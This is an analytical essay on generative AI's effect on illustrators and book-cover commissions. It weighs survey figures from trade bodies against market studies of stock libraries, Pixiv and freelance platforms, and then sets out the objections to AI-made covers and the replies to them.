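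Most of the published detail comes from *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a summary by the Beijing newspaper 新京报 of The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* (2026). More than half of the survey respondents said their income from illustration had fallen over the previous 12 months, and 22% of those said it had fallen by more than half. These figures cover falls for any reason, so they don't measure the effect of AI.

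Among respondents to the AOI's survey who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much money they had lost, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more over the previous 12 months. Four in ten put it at £5,000 or more, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more.

A £2,500 loss is roughly what a large publisher pays for one cover illustration. A £5,000 loss is far more serious, because most visual artists in Britain earn little from their art. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that people whose main occupation was visual art had a median self-employed income of £12,500 a year.

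At most 46% of respondents had lost work to AI, and some of them couldn't estimate the amount. So no more than about 18% of all respondents reported losing £5,000, and no more than about 11% reported losing £10,000.

The median loss was between £2,500 and £5,000. Doran's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* gave a much higher average of £9,262 per illustrator in 2025. The difference doesn't mean losses have shrunk, because a few illustrators who each lose a very large client can raise the average a lot while hardly affecting the median.

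The estimates could be too high or too low. An illustrator whose regular client switches to AI can work out what that client paid her the year before. If a new client never replies to her quote, she can only guess whether AI was the reason. She won't hear about jobs nobody contacted her about.

Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% reported losing work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. The overall figure was 46%, so about 42% of respondents must have put themselves in the marginalised group. Marginalised respondents may depend more on small clients with little money, who save the largest share of their budgets by generating pictures. People who have often been treated unfairly at work may also be quicker to suspect AI when a job falls through.

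Losing commissions may also be worse for disabled illustrators and others who face discrimination from employers. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) suggests that art can be a more accessible career for them. An illustrator who became a freelancer for that reason can't easily replace lost commissions with an office job.

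### Briefs, fees and deadlines

AI has also changed the jobs that illustrators still get. In the AOI survey, 62% had received AI-generated images in a client's brief or mood board, a collection of pictures that shows the look a client wants. Clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw an AI-generated image, 31% had come under pressure to accept lower fees, and 27% had been given shorter deadlines.

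Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, reported that some illustrators, including comics artists, had lost work to AI, and that clients had hired some to redraw or refine AI-generated pictures.

A generated image in a brief may do no harm, since art directors put other people's pictures on mood boards long before AI. It may even be clearer than a page of description. But a generated image usually looks finished, and much of an illustrator's skill goes into her first sketches. A client that likes a composition it has generated may expect her to reproduce it, and may think this deserves less time and money. That could explain part of the pressure on fees and deadlines, although clients with shrinking budgets would apply that pressure anyway.

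Redrawing a client's AI image can also cause legal trouble. In the United States the illustrator would probably own the copyright only in what she added, so she would have less to license. If she promises in her contract that nobody used generative AI to make the artwork, the client's own brief would contradict her. She should keep a copy of the brief and have the contract changed before she starts.

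Jiang and colleagues found similar changes among 378 professional visual artists, most of them in the United States. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 45% said they came across AI-generated images in their work every day, and another 25% said they did every week. One 3D artist who doesn't use image generators described having to "springboard off" pictures that clients had generated. A third of the artists reported shorter turnaround times, close to the 27% in the British survey even though the two groups were quite different, while 65% reported no change. AI seems likely to have shortened deadlines for a sizeable minority of artists, but not for most.

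### Who answers a survey about AI?

The Association of Illustrators (AOI) told illustrators in *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the invitation to the 2026 survey, that their answers would support campaigning and "direct conversations with government". It asked people to share the survey with illustrators, agents, educators and graduates across the UK, and it also wanted answers from those whom AI had not affected. But illustrators with plenty of work and no complaints have little reason to spend ten minutes on a survey, so they may be underrepresented.

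A small difference in illustrators' willingness to answer a survey can distort the result. If 300 of 1,000 illustrators had lost work to AI, and 20% of them responded but only 10% of the others did, the survey would have 60 responses from affected illustrators and 70 from unaffected ones. It would show that 46% had lost work, although the true share was 30%.

The same arithmetic can be used in reverse. The table shows what the true share of affected illustrators would be for each published result, depending on how much more likely they were to respond than other illustrators.

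| Affected illustrators' likelihood of answering, compared with others | True share behind the 32% in 2025 | True share behind the 46% in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 32% | 46% |
| 1.5 times | 24% | 36% |
| Twice | 19% | 30% |
| Three times | 14% | 22% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The AOI couldn't calculate a response rate because people shared the link and there is no count of how many saw it. The survey could also understate the share of illustrators affected, since those who gave up illustration after losing clients probably wouldn't answer. If affected illustrators were half as likely to answer as others, the true share would be 63%. That seems less plausible than the lower figures, because the survey appealed directly to people with losses to report.

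According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), about 600 of the Association of Photographers' estimated 3,000 members answered its latest survey, and 58% of them had lost work to AI. The true share among all members could range from about 12%, if none of the members who didn't respond had lost work, to about 92%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is realistic, but even with a known response rate, the answers alone can't rule out any figure in between.

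Campaigners sometimes apply survey respondents' answers to everybody. Doran, who runs the photographers' association, wrote in 2025 that AI had cost its members about £43.2 million, which is the respondents' average loss of £14,400 multiplied by all 3,000 members. That total is right only if the photographers who didn't answer lost as much on average as those who did.

### What the rise since 2025 shows

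The rise from 32% to 46% is more informative than either figure alone. If affected illustrators were twice as likely to answer in both years, the true shares would be 19% and 30%. Both are much lower than the published ones, but the share still rose. Chance is not a good explanation either, because with 549 answers it would normally move the result by only about four points in either direction. (Corrêa de Brito calls the increase 14%, but it is 14 percentage points, which makes the 2026 figure 44% higher than the 2025 one.)

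The comparison is misleading if different kinds of people answered in the two years. The 2025 figure apparently comes from a survey of about 5,000 people, roughly nine times as many as in 2026. When far fewer people answer, those who do may well be the ones who care most. If affected illustrators were as likely as everyone else to answer in 2025 but 1.8 times as likely in 2026, that alone could have produced the whole rise. That would be a large shift, so a change in who answered probably explains only part of the increase.

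A different mix of marginalised and other respondents could also have affected the overall figure, but by less. If marginalised illustrators had made up a fifth of the 2026 sample instead of about 42%, the overall figure would have been 41%. Even with none, it would have been 36%, still above the 2025 result.

The Association of Illustrators appears to have asked whether illustrators had ever lost work to AI, so somebody who lost one job in 2023 counts in every later survey. The share could therefore keep rising even if illustrators lost fewer jobs to AI each year. It reached 32% less than three years after image generators became widely available in 2022, then took more than a year to rise another 14 points. That looks like a fairly steady pace, so the survey gives little reason to think that illustrators are losing their first jobs to AI faster than before.

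In September 2024, 30% of photographers surveyed said they had lost work to AI, and five months later more than half did. AI is unlikely to have taken work from that many more photographers in so short a time, so a change in who answered probably explains some of the increase.

The share of photographers reporting lost commissioned work then stayed at 58% in both 2025 and 2026, while the average reported loss rose from £14,400 to £34,900, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026). A trade body could measure the trend better by asking the same people each time how much work they had lost in the past year.

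### Earlier surveys and other countries

The Society of Authors, which represents British writers, illustrators and translators, ran an earlier survey in January 2024. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reported 787 responses from the Society's 12,500 members and other authors. Of the illustrators, 26% said they had already lost work to AI and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income. At least 11% must therefore have lost income without losing work, presumably because clients paid them less.

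At that point, 12% of the illustrators had used AI in their work, but only 5% had used it because a publisher or other client asked them to.

The figures of 26%, 32% and 46% suggest that losses became more common, but they give little evidence of how quickly. The first comes from a different organisation, whose illustrators probably work mainly on books. Its 787 respondents also included many writers and translators, so the number of illustrators among them may have been quite small.

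Older survey figures reappeared in coverage of a January 2026 report, where readers could easily have mistaken them for new results. The AOI, the Society of Authors and three other organisations published the report, *Brave New World?*, which called for tighter regulation of AI. According to Creative Boom's *Brave New World*, it drew on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, including musicians, performers and photographers. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* reported that 26% of illustrators had lost commissions and 37% had lost earnings, the same figures as in the January 2024 survey. The Independent reported that nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled, which matches the AOI's 32%.

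Jiang and colleagues chose their participants more carefully than the trade bodies did. They recruited 35 artists at a professional convention or through trusted colleagues, and another 343 online, mostly through social media. The online recruits had to provide evidence that they were professionals, such as a portfolio. This kept out impostors, but it couldn't make the group representative. Some 99% of participants disliked generative AI, 92% strongly. The researchers acknowledge that people with strong, negative views may have been more likely to answer a survey about effects on the workplace. Jiang, who led the study, is also a professional illustrator.

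While 90% of respondents said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, only 54% said it had reduced their income, and 43% reported no effect on income. Some artists may have replaced lost jobs with other work, as did one who now relies on a single specialised contract. Others may be reporting what they see happening around them and expect to affect them later. A figure for lost opportunities therefore shouldn't be read as a figure for lost income.

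Japanese polls give lower figures. In a Freelance League of Japan poll with about 25,000 answers, 12% reported that AI had cost them income, and a 2026 Nikkei survey of about 300 creators found that 22% were affected. Both polls covered many kinds of creative work, so they can't show that Japanese illustrators are safer than British ones. The larger poll shows that thousands of people who have lost no money to AI will still answer a survey about it.

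### AI or a bad market?

The AOI warned in its report against blaming AI for all of illustrators' troubles. It pointed to the weak economy and a long squeeze on creative budgets, according to 新京报.

CREATe found that British visual artists' median self-employed income fell by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023. Image generators were widely available for only the last year or so of that period, so AI can't have caused more than a small part of the fall. If an illustrator earned less in 2026 than in 2025, the drop might be part of the same long decline rather than an effect of AI.

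Illustrators often mention several causes for lost work at once. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, one said that budgets had been cut, agencies had lost contracts and publications had closed. Another, who used to draw album covers and beer labels, called the past year "a ghost town". When a magazine closes, its illustrators lose work whether or not anyone uses AI. If the magazine moves to social media and generates its pictures there with AI, both the closure and the AI contribute to the loss, and a survey answer can't separate their effects.

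Photographers' experience suggests that losing work does not always mean losing income. In the survey where 58% had lost work to AI, respondents also reported that their income had risen by 10% in a year, according to PetaPixel. They had fewer commissions, so they may have charged more for each one or earned more from other work. The rise in income is hard to reconcile with an average loss of £34,900, unless a few photographers with very large clients account for much of that loss.

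Rising averages can also be misleading. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) covered a survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide by Hireillo, a service that helps clients find illustrators. Full-time illustrators were earning more and part-time ones less, but downthetubes' *Hireillo’s new State of Illustration 2025 report points to decline* (2025) noted that there were also fewer full-time illustrators. If the lowest-earning full-time illustrators quit or go part-time, the average for the rest rises even if nobody gets a better fee.

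### Publishing compared with other work

The AOI's 46% figure covers illustrators in every field, including advertising and magazines. Publishers may be replacing illustrators less than other clients are. Scott's *The 21% Who Feel Paid, and What They Have in Common*, a news brief about a survey of 380 illustrators, reports that 24% of those in publishing said AI had affected them, compared with 40% of those in motion work, such as animation.

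This evidence is thin because Scott gives the numbers second hand and the groups must have been fairly small. If each group had 100 people, chance alone could shift the 16-point gap by about 13 points either way. The survey also couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of a poor year.

An illustrator in the study by Jiang and colleagues said that publishing clients "definitely discourage AI" and enforce this strictly, while advertising clients are more relaxed. Hireillo's survey found that children's publishing was still a strong market. Copyright, promises to authors and the risk of a public row give large publishers more reason to limit their use of AI than a company making a short advertisement has.

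Publishing never paid especially well, however. The Daily Cartoonist's *Cartooning International* reported that almost 90% of British comics creators who earn money from traditional publishers make less than the national living wage, £22,308 a year, from comics. Many have other jobs, so their total income is higher, but someone who earns £8,000 a year from comics would still notice the loss of a single book.

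Trade bodies' surveys probably miss some of the people most exposed to competition from AI covers. Designers who sell low-cost covers to self-publishing authors seem less likely than established illustrators to belong to an association or see its survey. A 2026 graduate who never got a first commission also can't report a lost one, even if AI is the reason nobody hired her.

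## What do market data show that surveys cannot?

Art sites, marketplaces and government statisticians record what artists do, whether or not those artists have views on AI. Their records therefore largely avoid the self-selection that makes the Association of Illustrators' 46% figure hard to interpret. But nobody designed these records to track book covers, so each measures something that only partly resembles a cover commission.

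The strongest evidence of harm comes from stock images. On one large marketplace, sales of pictures made without AI fell by roughly 30% after it began accepting AI images. On the art site Pixiv, illustrators cut their uploads by about 10%. In studies of freelance platforms, estimates for image work range from almost no effect to a loss of about a sixth. US data on artists' pay and employment showed no collapse up to 2024.

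### How to separate AI from a bad market

To separate the effect of AI from that of a weak economy, researchers usually use difference-in-differences, a method that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes as common in studies of online freelancing. They choose one group of workers whom AI should affect strongly and another whom it should hardly affect, measure how much each group's work changed after the AI tool arrived, and subtract one change from the other.

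Suppose an image generator can make a good single picture but can't keep a character looking the same throughout a comic. A marketplace has these (invented) records:

| | Jobs a month before | Jobs a month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators | 200 | 150 | −25% |
| Comic artists | 100 | 90 | −10% |

The 10% fall in comic artists' jobs is an estimate of the market-wide decline. If illustrators' jobs had also fallen 10%, they would have gone from 200 a month to 180. They fell to 150, so the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 30 jobs a month, or about 17%. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted all 50 lost jobs as an effect of AI.

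The estimate is right only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Researchers check whether they did so in the months before the tool arrived. If they did, that is reassuring, but it can't prove that they would have continued to do so.

The estimate is also wrong if AI hurts the comparison group. If AI caused half of the fall in comic artists' jobs, the market alone would have left illustrators with 190 jobs, and AI would have eliminated 40. The estimate is too high if illustrators respond to AI by moving into comics, because each move lowers one group's total and raises the other's.

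### Uploads and bookmarks on Pixiv

Pixiv is the world's largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Its illustrators mostly post for free and earn money by selling subscriptions, taking paid requests or selling books elsewhere. On 3 October 2022, the company behind NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-assisted writing, launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics.

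Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used that gap to compare about 675,000 established illustrators with 60,000 comic artists. After the launch, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. Their work also got less attention, with about 30% fewer bookmarks per illustration. Viewers use bookmarks to save pictures they like.

Newcomers posted almost 90% of the AI pictures, and fewer than 0.5% of established artists went on to post mainly AI images. Newcomers who used AI uploaded about 15 illustrations a month each, compared with an average of 1.6 for established illustrators.

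Many Pixiv illustrators draw characters from franchises such as Pokémon, so Kim and colleagues also measured each franchise's exposure to AI images by dividing the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. Illustrators cut their uploads more in the more exposed franchises, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Going from almost no AI images to one for every two earlier illustrations was associated with about 7% fewer uploads, and a link that strong would turn up by chance about one time in 13. The link with bookmarks was much stronger. The same increase in AI images was associated with about 45% fewer bookmarks per picture.

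Kim and colleagues report that uploads fell by 14.3% among commercial illustrators, those who mostly posted links to shops or subscription sites, and by 9.4% among other illustrators. But the 14.3% is relative to commercial comic artists, whose uploads rose by about 12% compared with those of other comic artists. Compared with those other comic artists, commercial illustrators' uploads fell by only about 4%. The 14.3% figure is therefore right only if commercial illustrators' uploads would otherwise have risen as much as commercial comic artists' did. They might have, since both groups sell to similar fans, but the study can't confirm it.

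For anyone interested in covers, the main weakness of upload data is that an upload isn't a paid job. An illustrator may post less because she has fewer clients, because she has more of them, or because she is angry. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, a study of the Chinese art and writing site Lofter, supports the last explanation. It found that creators cut their activity in response to what the site's AI policy suggested about its commitment to them. The artists who disliked AI most and those with the largest followings cut back more than others.

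The Pixiv data also end in March 2023, six months after the launch. Newer generators are much better at keeping a character consistent, so comic artists would be a poor comparison group for a study of the 2026 market.

### A stock library that let AI in

In December 2022 a large stock image marketplace, which the researchers don't name, announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, except in pictures that feature real brands, for copyright reasons. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) used this exception to compare search terms where AI images could compete, such as "tennis ball", with brand names where they couldn't, such as Starbucks. They treated each of 1,841 search terms as a small market.

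The newest figures come from the abstract of a talk that Goldberg gave in May 2026, published in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). They show a market that grew while the part of it made without AI shrank:

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Dividing these estimates by one another gives a rough idea of what happened to the artists who stayed and didn't use AI. The number of artists not using AI fell by 29% and their total sales by 28%, so on average those who stayed each sold about as many pictures as before, but made about 20% more to do so. Goldberg's abstract suggests that the artists who left were producing lower-quality work, so part of the increase may be because the more productive artists stayed.

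The size of the market's growth is uncertain. The 2025 version of the study estimated that total sales rose 39%, less than half the later estimate. Both versions found that sales of images made without AI fell by around 30%, which makes that figure easier to trust.

Production without AI began to fall before any labelled AI image was on sale, dropping by about 14% in the six months between the policy's announcement and the date it took effect. Artists were apparently leaving because of what they expected to happen, much as on Lofter.

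Goldberg and Lam found that artists working without AI cut their output less in markets for pictures of people than in other markets, possibly because the marketplace requires a signed release from anyone recognisable. If that is the reason, stock pictures of wolves and castles have less protection than stock pictures of faces.

This study comes closest to what happened on *Fractal Noise* and *Gothikana*, whose covers used stock images. Its comparison can exaggerate the loss, because an artist who gives up on tennis balls and photographs Starbucks cups instead reduces one side and increases the other. Goldberg and Lam tested for this and got similar results. They also couldn't see the marketplace's sales records, so they estimated sales by checking whether each image had ever been sold.

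These payments are tiny by the standards of commissioned art. In the study's example, a buyer pays $30 a month for ten images and the artist gets a third, or $1 per image. A 30% fall in such income is serious for an artist with thousands of images in the library, but it is weak evidence of what a publisher will pay for a commissioned illustration.

### Small jobs on freelance platforms

Researchers have studied freelance platforms more than any other part of this market. Most of the results on images are early, and they don't agree.

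Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used work histories up to April 2023 for about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, a large marketplace for short contracts. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) counted the jobs that clients advertised on another leading platform. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) included a test of image work in an appendix. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) is the closest to illustration because it examined a Chinese platform where clients order artwork, before and after an image model leaked online.

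| Study | What it measured for image work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs and earnings per freelancer in design, image editing and art | 2.1% fewer jobs, 5.2% lower earnings |
| *Who Is AI Replacing?* | Job advertisements for image creation | 17% fewer |
| *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* | Demand, supply and hiring in image-related work | Little effect |
| *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* | Prices and revenue for artwork | Average price down 646 yuan, artists' revenue up 56% |

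*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), which surveys this research before turning to freelancers in Kenya, treats the contradictions as a sign of how hard it is to measure such effects in detail. Some of the disagreement arises because clients often post jobs and then hire nobody, so the number of advertisements differs from the number of contracts. When a client generates a quick logo instead of advertising for one, the number of advertisements falls even if freelancers would have earned almost nothing from the job.

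The comparison groups differ too. Hui and colleagues compared image freelancers with freelancers in other occupations, excluding writers because ChatGPT affected them. *Who Is AI Replacing?* used jobs that need more manual work as its comparison group. According to The Decoder, these included audio and video editing, which clients had shown little interest in handing to AI.

Revenue rose in the Chinese study even though prices fell, so customers must have ordered many more pictures. Cheaper art may have attracted people who had never commissioned any, such as fans who wanted a portrait of a game character. Artists may have benefited from this, but the revenue figure doesn't show which artists earned the money. If those who used the leaked model took most of the new orders, those who painted by hand could have lost income while the market grew, as happened in the stock library.

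Hui and colleagues also looked for evidence that good work protects freelancers and found none. If anything, freelancers with higher past earnings lost more, possibly because they kept charging higher prices when a cheap substitute appeared.

All these results describe tools that are now years out of date. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), a newer Upwork study, follows 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Contracts fell by 7% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to unexposed ones, and by 9.6% in the last four quarters. These estimates are for AI-exposed occupations in general, so they don't show what happened to illustrators.

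Siddiq and Zhang measured how exposed occupations are to AI that works with text. Translation, the most exposed occupation, scores 0.8 on their scale. Illustration scores 0.05 and graphic design scores zero, so illustrators and designers are mostly in the comparison group. If image generators have taken work from them since 2022, the comparison group has been shrinking too, and the study understates the damage to translators and writers. It provides no estimate for illustrators.

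The study also found that, in the exposed occupations, clients came to care less about a freelancer's experience, education and reputation and more about price, and demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Something similar could happen in illustration if art directors come to think that anyone with the right software can deliver an acceptable picture, though nobody seems to have tested this.

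More recent evidence for images is weaker but suggests a split between cheap and expensive work. In April 2026, Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* listed simple graphic design among the kinds of freelance work that AI had hit hardest. It also cited an Upwork report that contracts worth more than $1,000 had increased. Upwork has an obvious interest in reporting such an increase, and its figure covers many kinds of work. But a commissioned cover for a large publisher costs well over $1,000, so if the split is real, it favors trade illustrators over designers who sell $100 covers.

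### Artists' pay and employment in the United States

The economist Christos Makridis looked at artists' whole working lives instead of one website. His study appeared in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, and he summarised it for the polling company Gallup. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* compares artistic occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could affect little. On his scale of exposure to AI, composers scored about 0.70, animators 0.54 and art directors around 0.50, while actors scored 0.18 and dancers 0.04.

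Between 2017 and 2024, pay followed similar trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employment grew more slowly in some exposed occupations in 2023, but the differences were modest. Census data, which include freelancers, unlike payroll data, showed that artists in exposed occupations earned slightly more in 2023, though this gain partly faded in 2024. They also worked longer hours from 2022.

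If AI had wiped out a large share of artists' income by 2024, the Census data should have shown it. The data are much less suited to detecting damage to one trade, such as book illustration. US statistics group illustrators with painters and sculptors, so the combined figures could hide a fall in cover commissions. Average income can also rise because low earners have left the category, as may have happened in Hireillo's survey.

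Another problem is that Makridis, like Siddiq and Zhang, used an exposure scale designed for language models, which does not measure how well Midjourney can replace an illustrator. The scores also depend on how researchers count tasks. Animators score 0.54 in Makridis's study and 0.05 in Siddiq and Zhang's, although both used scores from the same 2024 research. This is probably because Siddiq and Zhang counted only tasks that a language model could speed up greatly on its own, whereas Makridis also included tasks it could merely assist with.

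The pandemic may also distort his comparison. Dancers and actors, who are among the least exposed artists, lost much of their work in 2020 and were still recovering when ChatGPT appeared. Their recovery would make the most exposed artists look worse, so it can't explain why he found no collapse, but it may account for some of the weak employment growth in 2023.

Job advertisements are more up to date but less reliable. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* (2026) reported that US advertisements for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300. But Adobe took the first count from the job site Indeed and two portfolio sites, and the second from the data company Revelio Labs, after Indeed changed its policy. The change of source alone could easily have produced the 8% difference. The figures mostly concern employed staff, and Adobe sells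 AI tools to the employers.

### How one illustrator would look in each dataset

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a single person can appear in several datasets and be doing well in one and badly in another. Imagine an illustrator with the following income:

| Source of income | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers for large publishers, at $3,500 each | $7,000 (two covers) | $10,500 (three covers) |
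| Small jobs on Upwork, at $150 each | $1,800 (twelve jobs) | $900 (six jobs) |
| Stock images | $200 | $140 |
| Total | $9,000 | $11,540 |

Suppose an illustrator has lost half her jobs on Upwork and 30% of her stock library sales, but her income has risen by 28%. Studies of Upwork and the stock library would record the losses, while Census data would record the rise. If she had stopped posting on Pixiv in protest against AI, the site's records would suggest that she had given up altogether. Payroll statistics would leave her out, as they did in 2022, because she has no employer. If a trade body asked whether she had lost work to AI, she could truthfully answer yes.

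Suppose instead that the publishers had replaced her with generated images and she had kept her other income. She would have lost $7,000, or 78% of her income, and Upwork, Pixiv and the stock library would have no record of the loss.

The platforms also have little influence on trade covers because they handle much smaller jobs. Across all occupations, freelancers in the study by Hui and colleagues earned an average of about $200 a month on Upwork. A large publisher pays more for one cover than these freelancers earned there in a year.

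### The missing count of cover commissions

None of these studies measures how many covers publishers commission or what they pay for them, and no public dataset appears to. Reedsy publishes average prices for covers on its marketplace, but its customers are mostly self-publishing authors. Karla Ortiz's list of publishers' fees gives a range for a single, unstated date, so it can't show a trend.

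The publishers themselves have most of the information, in contracts, invoices and production files. To show what AI has done to commissions, their records would need to contain the following:

| What the records need | Why |
|---|---|
| Every title published, including those without a commissioned cover | A generated cover leaves no commission to count |
| Where each main picture came from: a commission, staff designer, stock library, earlier edition or AI tool, or no picture at all | A fall in commissions may have nothing to do with AI |
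| The fee, together with the rights it bought | A slightly higher fee for the full copyright is really a pay cut |
| Commissions that the publisher cancelled, and any cancellation fee | Otherwise an illustrator dropped after the sketches disappears from the count |
| A code number for each illustrator | It would show whether newcomers still get work |
| Genre, format and expected sales | Fantasy hardcovers and cookbooks have different needs and budgets |
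| How anyone used AI, and what the publisher checked | Tor's files would have listed the picture on *Fractal Noise* as an ordinary stock image |
| The same details from about 2018 | Researchers need the trend before image generators arrived |

Counting commissions alone would be misleading. Suppose a publisher released 400 titles in 2021 and commissioned illustrations for 160 covers at an average of $3,000, then released 320 titles in 2026 and commissioned illustrations for 120 covers at an average of $3,300. Illustrators would have lost a quarter of the commissions, but total spending on them would have fallen by only 17.5% because the average fee rose by 10%.

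Most of that loss would have come from publishing fewer books. The publisher commissioned pictures for 40% of its covers in 2021, and at that rate it would have commissioned 128 for 320 titles. So only eight of the 40 lost commissions came from a change in how it made covers, and AI may not have been responsible for all eight. Some of those books might have had covers with only lettering, which cost less than either a painting or a careful designer's work with an image generator.

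The average fee could also have risen just because the publisher stopped commissioning its cheapest covers. Something similar happened on the platform studied in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, where the writing and coding jobs that remained after ChatGPT was released were more complex and better paid.

Some authors' contracts forbid AI covers, which could give researchers a comparison group, much as brand names did in the stock library. If AI were replacing illustrators, commissions should fall more for authors without such a clause. Authors with enough bargaining power to get the clause probably also get better covers, so researchers would have to compare how each group's commissions changed since 2021, not how many each group gets today. They would also have to allow for publishers moving illustration budgets between the two groups.

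One publisher's records probably wouldn't be enough. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the commissioned share from 40% to 36%, researchers would need about 2,300 titles from before the change and as many from after it. A publisher with 400 titles a year would take almost six years to produce each set, so several would have to pool their records with the names removed. They might be reluctant, because publishers generally treat fees as confidential. Illustration agencies could supply fees from many publishers, but they have no record of covers that publishers never contacted them about.

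## What are the objections to AI-made covers, and how are they answered?

Some objections to AI-made covers would stand even if publishers opened their records and these showed that illustrators had lost no commissions. Critics also say that developers trained the models on artists' work without permission, that the covers mislead readers, and that the pictures are dull. Some authors and designers who use AI openly have answers to these objections. Several of the answers are good, though most suit a self-publishing author with no budget much better than a large publisher.

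### "Essentially stolen"

Sarah Baker, the executive director of SCBWI, a society of children's book writers and illustrators, complained that the people whose work is behind Google's Gemini Storybook, an app that makes illustrated stories to order, got neither credit nor payment. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes several similar replies to the announcement of an early children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. In one, a children's author and illustrator wrote of "stolen artwork". *AI and the Future of Book Covers*, on the horror writers' site Horror Tree, makes the same case more calmly, saying the main problem is that the artists never consented and nobody has paid them.

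US courts haven't settled whether training AI on illustrators' work is legal. But even if judges rule that it's fair use, an illustrator can reasonably resent a company that used twenty years of her covers to build a tool that competes with her.

The fullest reply comes from Damonza, a cover studio that works both with and without AI. In *Addressing Concerns*, the studio's designer argues that people learn the same way AI does. Clients send the designer pages of copyrighted pictures as inspiration, and the designer has studied thousands of other people's covers without asking permission. The designer asks what the difference is, if any, when a computer does this.

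Scale is probably the best answer to the argument that human artists also learn from each other's work, as it is when illustrators complain about copied styles. Artists who publish a painting expect other artists to learn from it, but those who posted paintings in 2012 didn't expect a company to copy the files, along with millions of others, and sell the result to publishers worldwide. This doesn't prove the training was wrong, but it explains why artists who never minded imitators object to the training.

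Damonza also bars its designers from naming real people or artists in prompts. This is a good rule because it prevents the kind of imitation that hurts a living painter most, but it doesn't change how the developer trained the model. The studio acknowledges in *AI Book Covers in 2025* that most models have absorbed billions of images, many of them copyrighted and often without permission. Clients who object can tick a box to keep AI out of their covers, but the artists whose work trained the model have no equivalent choice. Some services do let artists ask developers to leave their pictures out of future training.

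A model trained only on licensed pictures would be a better reply to the objection about consent. Béchard and Kreiman, in *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, recommend Moonvalley, an AI video company, because it uses only licensed data. Doing the same for still pictures would meet the objection, provided the artists themselves had agreed. An artist who accepted a stock library's terms years ago may not have realised that they allowed training.

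Licensing would do less for illustrators' income. Suppose a developer paid $20 million for the right to train on 200 million pictures, or ten cents each. An illustrator with 300 of those pictures would get $30, and the finished model would compete with her for $3,500 commissions just as effectively as an unlicensed one. She might reasonably refuse, but the developer could probably manage without her pictures.

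### Saving money on illustrators

Another person who replied to the announcement of the AI children's book called such covers "a slap in the face" to everyone who pays artists and photographers. In the same thread, someone said their sister had been paid around $3,000 by a big publisher for a children's novel's cover and 70 illustrations, or about $42 a picture. If the account is accurate, AI would have saved that publisher little money, and the illustrator could hardly have lowered her price.

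Fees for cover art were low before image generators existed. The illustrator Lisa Sheehan told Creative Boom that cover art paid her around £450 fifteen years ago and that some clients now offer £350. For most of that period, image generators could not produce a usable cover.

The usual reply to the objection that AI covers take work from illustrators is that stock photographs already did. The Hindu pointed out that a Canva template and a few stock images can already produce a cover in minutes. It makes no difference to the illustrator who loses the commission whether the publisher licensed a photograph or typed a prompt, but it does to the stock photographer, who chose to upload the picture and earns something from each licence, even if only a dollar. When a designer generates the picture instead, the money goes to a software company. Illustrators can also fairly answer that having lost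 this kind of work before is no reason to lose more of it.

The reply about small budgets is more convincing. Giulio Savo, a self-publishing children's author in New Hampshire, told a local newspaper that the stories and words were his, "but I'm not an illustrator" (Hughes 2026, *Claremont author faces criticism over AI art in new book*). If an author like Savo would otherwise have used no pictures, or a ready-made cover, no illustrator has lost a commission. In StoryQuest Books' *How Self-Publishing Authors Can Save Time and Money with AI-Generated Illustrations*, another author recommends AI illustration to anyone planning a picture book. But some authors who follow that advice would otherwise have hired an illustrator, and designers who sell ready-made covers for $69 can lose sales even when no illustrator loses a commission.

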